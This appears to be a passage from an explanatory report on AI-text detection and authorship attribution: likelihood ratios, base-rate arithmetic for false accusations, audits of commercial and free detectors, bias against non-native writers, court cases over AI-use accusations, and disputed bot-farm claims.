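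An expert who reports a likelihood ratio must also state which alternative it was calculated against. "Claude rather than Gemini", "Claude rather than any other model" and "Claude rather than a person" are different comparisons, and the same text can be strong evidence for one and weak evidence for another.

It should be easier to hide the expected answer from the analyst when the possible authors are models rather than people. Someone else can mix the disputed posts with posts from known sources and remove the labels, and models can easily generate new decoys.

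### When a person writes with a model's help

Both sides in the Federalist dispute assumed that each essay had one main author, and even there the assumption caused problems. One disputed essay lost a single "upon" between its newspaper version and the book edition that Mosteller and Wallace used, and that edit made it look about 16 times more like Madison's. Results were unclear for another essay, which Hamilton and Madison are thought to have written jointly, possibly because Madison had borrowed much of it from the English diplomat Sir William Temple.

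A language model can make hundreds of such edits in seconds, so Mikros advises experts to treat AI involvement as a rival explanation in every case. Suppose a suspect's own letters match their known style 90% of the time, and other people's letters match it 1% of the time. If a threatening letter matches, the likelihood ratio is 90 against the suspect. Now suppose that, if somebody else wrote the letter, there is a 10% chance that they had a model copy the suspect's style, and that such copies match 80% of the time. The chance of a match from another writer rises from 1% to 8.9%, and the ratio falls to about 10. In Jemama and Kumar's experiment, a model needed only two paragraphs of a person's writing to produce imitations that nearly always passed.

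The same possibility weakens evidence that clears a suspect. With the original figures, a letter that does not match is about ten times less probable if the suspect wrote it than if somebody else did. Suppose there is an even chance that the suspect would have had a model rewrite the letter, and that only 5% of rewritten letters still match. The suspect's letters would then fail to match 52.5% of the time, compared with 99% for other people's letters, so a mismatch would only about halve the odds that the suspect wrote the letter. Defence lawyers and prosecutors can both use this argument, and the expert needs some evidence of how likely it is that a model was involved.

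For many disputes the better question is how much the model contributed. Mikros describes work by Cheng and colleagues that splits this into identifying the model's role (main author, editor or paraphraser) and estimating its share on a continuous scale. He recommends that experts report a degree of involvement with a margin of uncertainty. But the methods are weakest on text with mixed authorship, where such estimates are most needed. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues that he cites, detectors did poorly when people and a model took turns writing short passages, or when people had edited the model's sentences.

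Evidence of how someone wrote a text can answer questions of authorship more directly than the text itself can. Mikros suggests that courts, universities and regulators could require writers to disclose any help they received from AI. An expert would then check the writer's account, which Mikros considers easier than working out a model's contribution from the text alone.

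## How often is a match wrong, and who is harmed?

A forensic expert usually examines one document and a few suspects. A platform that screens all its accounts runs an imperfect test many thousands of times, so even a small error rate produces many wrong accusations. Suppose AI agents run 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts, and the platform's detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 900 accounts correctly and 990 wrongly.

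| AI-run accounts among 100,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 53% |

If $\pi$ is the share of accounts that agents run, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

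With 1,000 AI-run accounts, 99% of flags would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged fewer than about one genuine account in 11,000.

A benchmark score doesn't reflect this, because the people who build a benchmark decide how much machine text it contains. On a test with 1,000 accounts of each kind, the detector with the 1% error rate would be 94.5% accurate, and 99% of its flags would be right. On the platform, its accuracy would rise to 98.9%, but most of its flags would be wrong.

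Distribution shift can also raise the false positive rate. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained a simple word-frequency classifier to detect machine-written Czech. It was 99.2% accurate on new texts of the kind it had trained on, but it flagged 80% of university thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT as machine-written.

### Links between accounts

The number of false links grows faster when a method compares accounts with one another, because $n$ accounts make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs, so a method that wrongly links one in a million unrelated pairs will report about 50 false links.

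Suppose that 20 operators on this platform run five accounts each. Each operator's accounts form ten pairs, so there are 200 true links. If the method finds 180 of them along with 50 false ones, 78% of its links are right. But the true links all fall among the same 100 accounts, while the false ones involve up to 100 others, so the method can flag about as many innocent accounts as guilty ones. On a platform with ten times as many accounts and operators, it would find 1,800 true links and about 5,000 false ones.

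An investigator could discard any link between two accounts that link to no others. If one operator runs five accounts, they should all link to one another, whereas random false links rarely share an account. This works only if the errors are random, and false links between strangers who use the same model or follow the same news will also form clusters.

An error rate of one in a million is also hard to establish. If a method makes no mistakes in $n$ independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. A researcher would therefore need to test about three million unrelated pairs without a single false link.

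### Measured false positive rates

In several recent audits, researchers ran detectors on text that people almost certainly wrote, because it dates from before ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 passages, from restaurant reviews to novels. The research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial products in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 well-known writers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used essays by applicants to an American master's programme.

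Two other audits tested only detectors that anyone can download. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native English writers had sent to an editing service. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, ran five on 1,530 Kazakh passages from encyclopedias, news, websites and student work.

| Audit | Wrongly flagged by commercial detectors | Wrongly flagged by free detectors |
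|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram almost 0%; GPTZero and Originality.ai at most 1% on longer texts | Up to 78% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram and GPTZero 0%; Originality.ai 4% | Not tested |
| Isley and colleagues | Pangram 0.3% of applicants; GPTZero 0.8% | Not tested |
| Park, Jeong and Kim | Not tested | 0% to 100% |
| Ozaman | Not tested | 0% to 81% |

The 78% figure comes from BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief on the audit. The 1% figure comes from The Decoder, which also reports that GPTZero and Originality.ai struggled with very short texts. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai made most of its errors on fiction, where it flagged one passage in ten.

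The commercial detectors are clearly better, but even with zero errors in 495 passages, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. That would mean some 600 wrong flags among the 99,000 genuine accounts in the example. The passages also came from professional writers, not from students or people posting in a second language. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Pangram estimates its own error rate at one in 25,000 essays, while Turnitin, another vendor, reports about one in 200 for itself. On 100,000 papers a year, those rates would produce 4 and about 500 false flags, respectively. Confirming Pangram's figure would take about 75,000 human texts, far more than Epoch AI or Jabarian and Imas used.

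A false positive rate of 0% can also mean that a detector flags nothing. One of the five detectors Ozaman tested flagged no human-written Kazakh passages, but it caught no machine-written ones either. The other four flagged too many passages. Ozaman calculates that if 5% of submitted texts were machine-written, honest writers would have written 93% of the texts flagged by the detector Fakespot and 97% of those flagged by another, TMR. Some of the human passages had faults, such as ending abruptly or reading like machine translation, but TMR also flagged 28 of the 33 that Ozaman had checked and found sound.

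Ozaman then raised each detector's threshold until it flagged only 1% of a separate set of human texts. At that setting, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the machine text. A detector that Ozaman built for Kazakh caught 85% of the text from generators it was trained on and wrongly flagged 0.9% of human passages. But if 5% of texts were machine-written, about one in six of its flags would be wrong.

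Short texts are even riskier. Fakespot flagged 26% of the full human passages, but 88% when Ozaman cut them to their first 50 words, roughly the length of a post on X. One cause, at least for a detector that Ozaman trained, was that the machine texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones, so it learned to associate short length with AI. But in Jabarian and Imas's audit, Pangram's error rates stayed low even on texts under 50 words.

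### Which writers the errors fall on

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025) describes the best-known evidence of bias, a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum, written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but almost none of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

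Liang and colleagues argued that people with a limited vocabulary write more predictably, and that the detectors treated predictable text as machine-written. Al Ali and colleagues later gave the same essays to Plagramme, a commercial detector, which flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. This is a large improvement, but the gap between the two groups is still serious. Plagramme's scores barely depended on how predictable the essays were, so something else must have caused the remaining errors.

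Some studies find little or no gap. Isley and colleagues found no difference in false positives between domestic and international applicants, or for those who had taken an English test. In Czech, Plagramme wrongly flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of essays by native speakers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Czech learners' many grammatical mistakes make their writing less predictable, which seems to outweigh the effect of their smaller vocabulary. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) concludes that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native writers.

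Writing style affects a detector's result even when the author stays the same. Park, Jeong and Kim compared manuscripts with versions that professional human editors had corrected. After editing, the detector Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 32% of the pre-ChatGPT manuscripts, up from 25%, while another detector, MAGE, flagged 8%, down from 17%. An honest author who pays for an editor may therefore become more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector a journal uses.

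There is less evidence about other groups. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. The difference was statistically significant, but the detector is old, some posts may have been machine-written, and the researchers could not confirm who was autistic. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino ones to say so.

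### People who challenged an accusation

Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, was reported for using AI on a paper that he said he wrote himself with help from the university's tutors. According to Newsday, an official denied his appeal and wrote that other faculty had also reviewed the matter. Adelphi told the court that its detection software, Turnitin, was reliable and that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and ten years of grading. In January 2026, a New York judge ruled for Newby in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), requiring the university to reverse the discipline and expunge his record.

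CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports the ruling as a finding that he had not used AI. The law firm LCW attributes the result to an unfair process, and advises schools to have appeals decided by someone not involved in the original decision. The difference matters to other students because a ruling about procedure does not settle how much weight a detector's score deserves.

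A student at the University of Houston-Downtown who received an F for alleged AI use won on appeal, without a lawsuit, according to *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026). In the Netherlands, the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, cleared one student, whose thesis contained AI hallucinations (false material made up by a model), but not two others, according to *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (Cursor, 2026). A detector that flagged the first student's thesis would have been right that it contained AI text, but the court did not consider that use fraud.

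A court in Dubai upheld a student's dismissal for using AI in a thesis, as Ali (2026) reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*. The evidence included fabricated references, which, unlike a detector's score, anyone can check by looking them up.

Challenging an accusation in court can publicly link a student's name to it, even if the challenge succeeds. A University of Michigan student who is suing over what she calls wrongful discipline for AI use may not do so as "Jane Doe", according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

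### Accusing a whole group

These students could at least see what they were accused of, but people accused as part of a large group have no individual charge to answer. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 fake accounts, which it suspected were Chinese. About 200 of them had posted that AI data centres raise household electricity bills and strain the power grid. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X gave no further detail about the operators, their ties to China, how many people the posts reached or what the other accounts were doing.

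Without an error rate, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 200,000 accounts on X's list belonged to real people. If 99.9% of the list were correct, about 200 accounts would still have belonged to genuine users, which is as many as posted about data centres.

The announcement also gives very little information about other opponents of data centres. If 100,000 accounts on X criticised them and 200 were fake, calling a random critic a bot would be wrong 499 times out of 500. X described the debate as legitimate. But according to another TechRadar headline, Republicans asked the FBI to investigate anti-data-centre sentiment as a Chinese psychological operation, although Republicans led 55% of the opposition. The presence of foreign accounts in the debate made it easier to cast doubt on everyone who shared their opinion.

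There was even less evidence for the claims in October 2026 that drone strikes on Yandex had silenced Russian bots. Graphika tested the claims and found that six of the most widely shared posts had 6.3 million views in total. The most cited chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. But most of that traffic comes from the software that collects web pages for Yandex's search engine, and the chart did not count social media accounts. One version, with 674,000 views, showed the chart beside the logo of the British party Reform UK.

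Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, then shared a different chart, with no platform or source given, in which activity around the German party AfD fell by 30% and later by 56%. The next day the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim under a headline about a collapse in pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity.

Graphika found that the AfD-related accounts it follows published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October, 4% fewer than the 42,040 they had published a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, their Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. This is good evidence that posting did not collapse, but it does not rule out Russian-run accounts in these communities. A few dozen could have gone silent without noticeably changing the total, and operators whose equipment did not depend on Yandex would have kept posting.

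### When a correct match does harm

False positive rates account only for harm from wrong matches. If a government uses writing to identify an anonymous critic, a correct match endangers the critic, and a more accurate method increases that danger. Methods that link forum accounts to real names at 99% precision already exist. At that precision, a police list of 100 names would include about one person identified by mistake and 99 who had lost their anonymity.

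A dissident can hide their writing style by having a chatbot rewrite every post. A platform that treats machine-written text as a sign of a fake account would then flag the dissident. The detector would be right about the text, but the platform would be punishing a real person for taking a reasonable precaution.

The same applies to people who use AI to write in a second language. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants to a master's programme, compared with 39% of domestic applicants, and Isley and colleagues found no sign that false positives explain the gap. Any rule against machine-written text therefore affects people from abroad more, even if the detector makes no mistakes. These applicants knew that the programme had forbidden AI, but most social networks have no such rule for ordinary posts.

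### Acting on imperfect evidence

Refusing to act until the evidence is certain also does harm. Most covert accounts reach almost nobody, but a few networks, like the largest in Meta's August report, build a real following. People also judge text without a detector. The admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' experiment had none, and GPTZero did not flag about a third of the essays they suspected were written by AI. They gave suspected essays lower marks, and applicants could not contest a suspicion that nobody had recorded.

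How strong the evidence must be depends on what the platform does with it. If acting against a fake account brings a benefit $B$ and acting against a genuine one does harm $H$, then acting is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the account is fake satisfies

$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

If wrongly suspending a person does nine times as much harm as suspending a fake account does good, the platform should suspend only when it is more than 90% sure. The flags in the first row of the example are right only 48% of the time, so they don't justify suspension. Privately asking the account holder to confirm their identity might do only a tenth as much harm as catching a fake does good, which would make it worthwhile when the platform is more than 9% sure. That request could do enormous harm to a dissident, so the calculation is not the same for every user.

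Corroborating evidence can greatly raise the probability that a flag is right. Suppose the platform checks its 1,890 flagged accounts for an unusual match in posting times, a signal that appears in 80% of AI-run accounts and 1% of genuine ones. About 720 AI-run accounts and 10 genuine ones would still be flagged, so almost 99% of these flags would be right. But the check would miss 180 AI-run accounts that the first test had caught.

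That calculation assumes that the two signals err independently, but a second AI-text detector may make the same mistakes as the first. If the seven detectors in the 2023 experiment had erred independently, they would have unanimously flagged at most three of the 91 TOEFL essays, but they unanimously flagged 18. A teacher who ran all seven on one of those 18 essays might have accused an innocent student.

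Abstaining on doubtful cases also reduces false positives. GPTZero labels a text as human, AI or mixed and gives a confidence level. Isley and colleagues counted only high-confidence "AI" verdicts as positives. When they also counted mixed and less confident verdicts, the false positive rate for single essays rose about tenfold. But a cautious rule misses more AI text, which is most likely to benefit careful operators. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors missed at most 1% of passages that a model wrote from a simple prompt, but 10% to 18% of those in which it imitated a particular writer.

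Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution choose its threshold openly by first deciding the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, such as 0.5%. It then adjusts every detector to meet that limit and compares how much machine text each one still catches. Only Pangram met the 0.5% limit without losing accuracy. Even at that limit, a detector would wrongly flag 495 of the 99,000 genuine accounts in the example, so a platform looking for something rare needs a much stricter limit than a university where AI use is common. In Isley and colleagues' data, GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants in 2025. If its false positive rate was still 0.8%, at most about one in 70 of those flags was wrong.

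Setting the threshold takes more human text than institutions may expect. Ozaman used 391 passages to set a threshold at a 1% false positive rate, and calculates that the true rate could be from 0.4% to 2.6%. The measured rate can also become outdated, since vendors can update their detectors without notice. Jabarian and Imas therefore call for regular published audits, similar to bank stress tests.

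Appeals correct individual errors, and if a platform publishes the results, they can also show how often it is wrong. Successful appeals can understate the error rate because some innocent people will give up, or overstate it because an AI agent can write a convincing appeal for a fake account. A platform could get a better estimate by having investigators check a random sample of its flagged accounts against log-in records, without seeing the detector's score.
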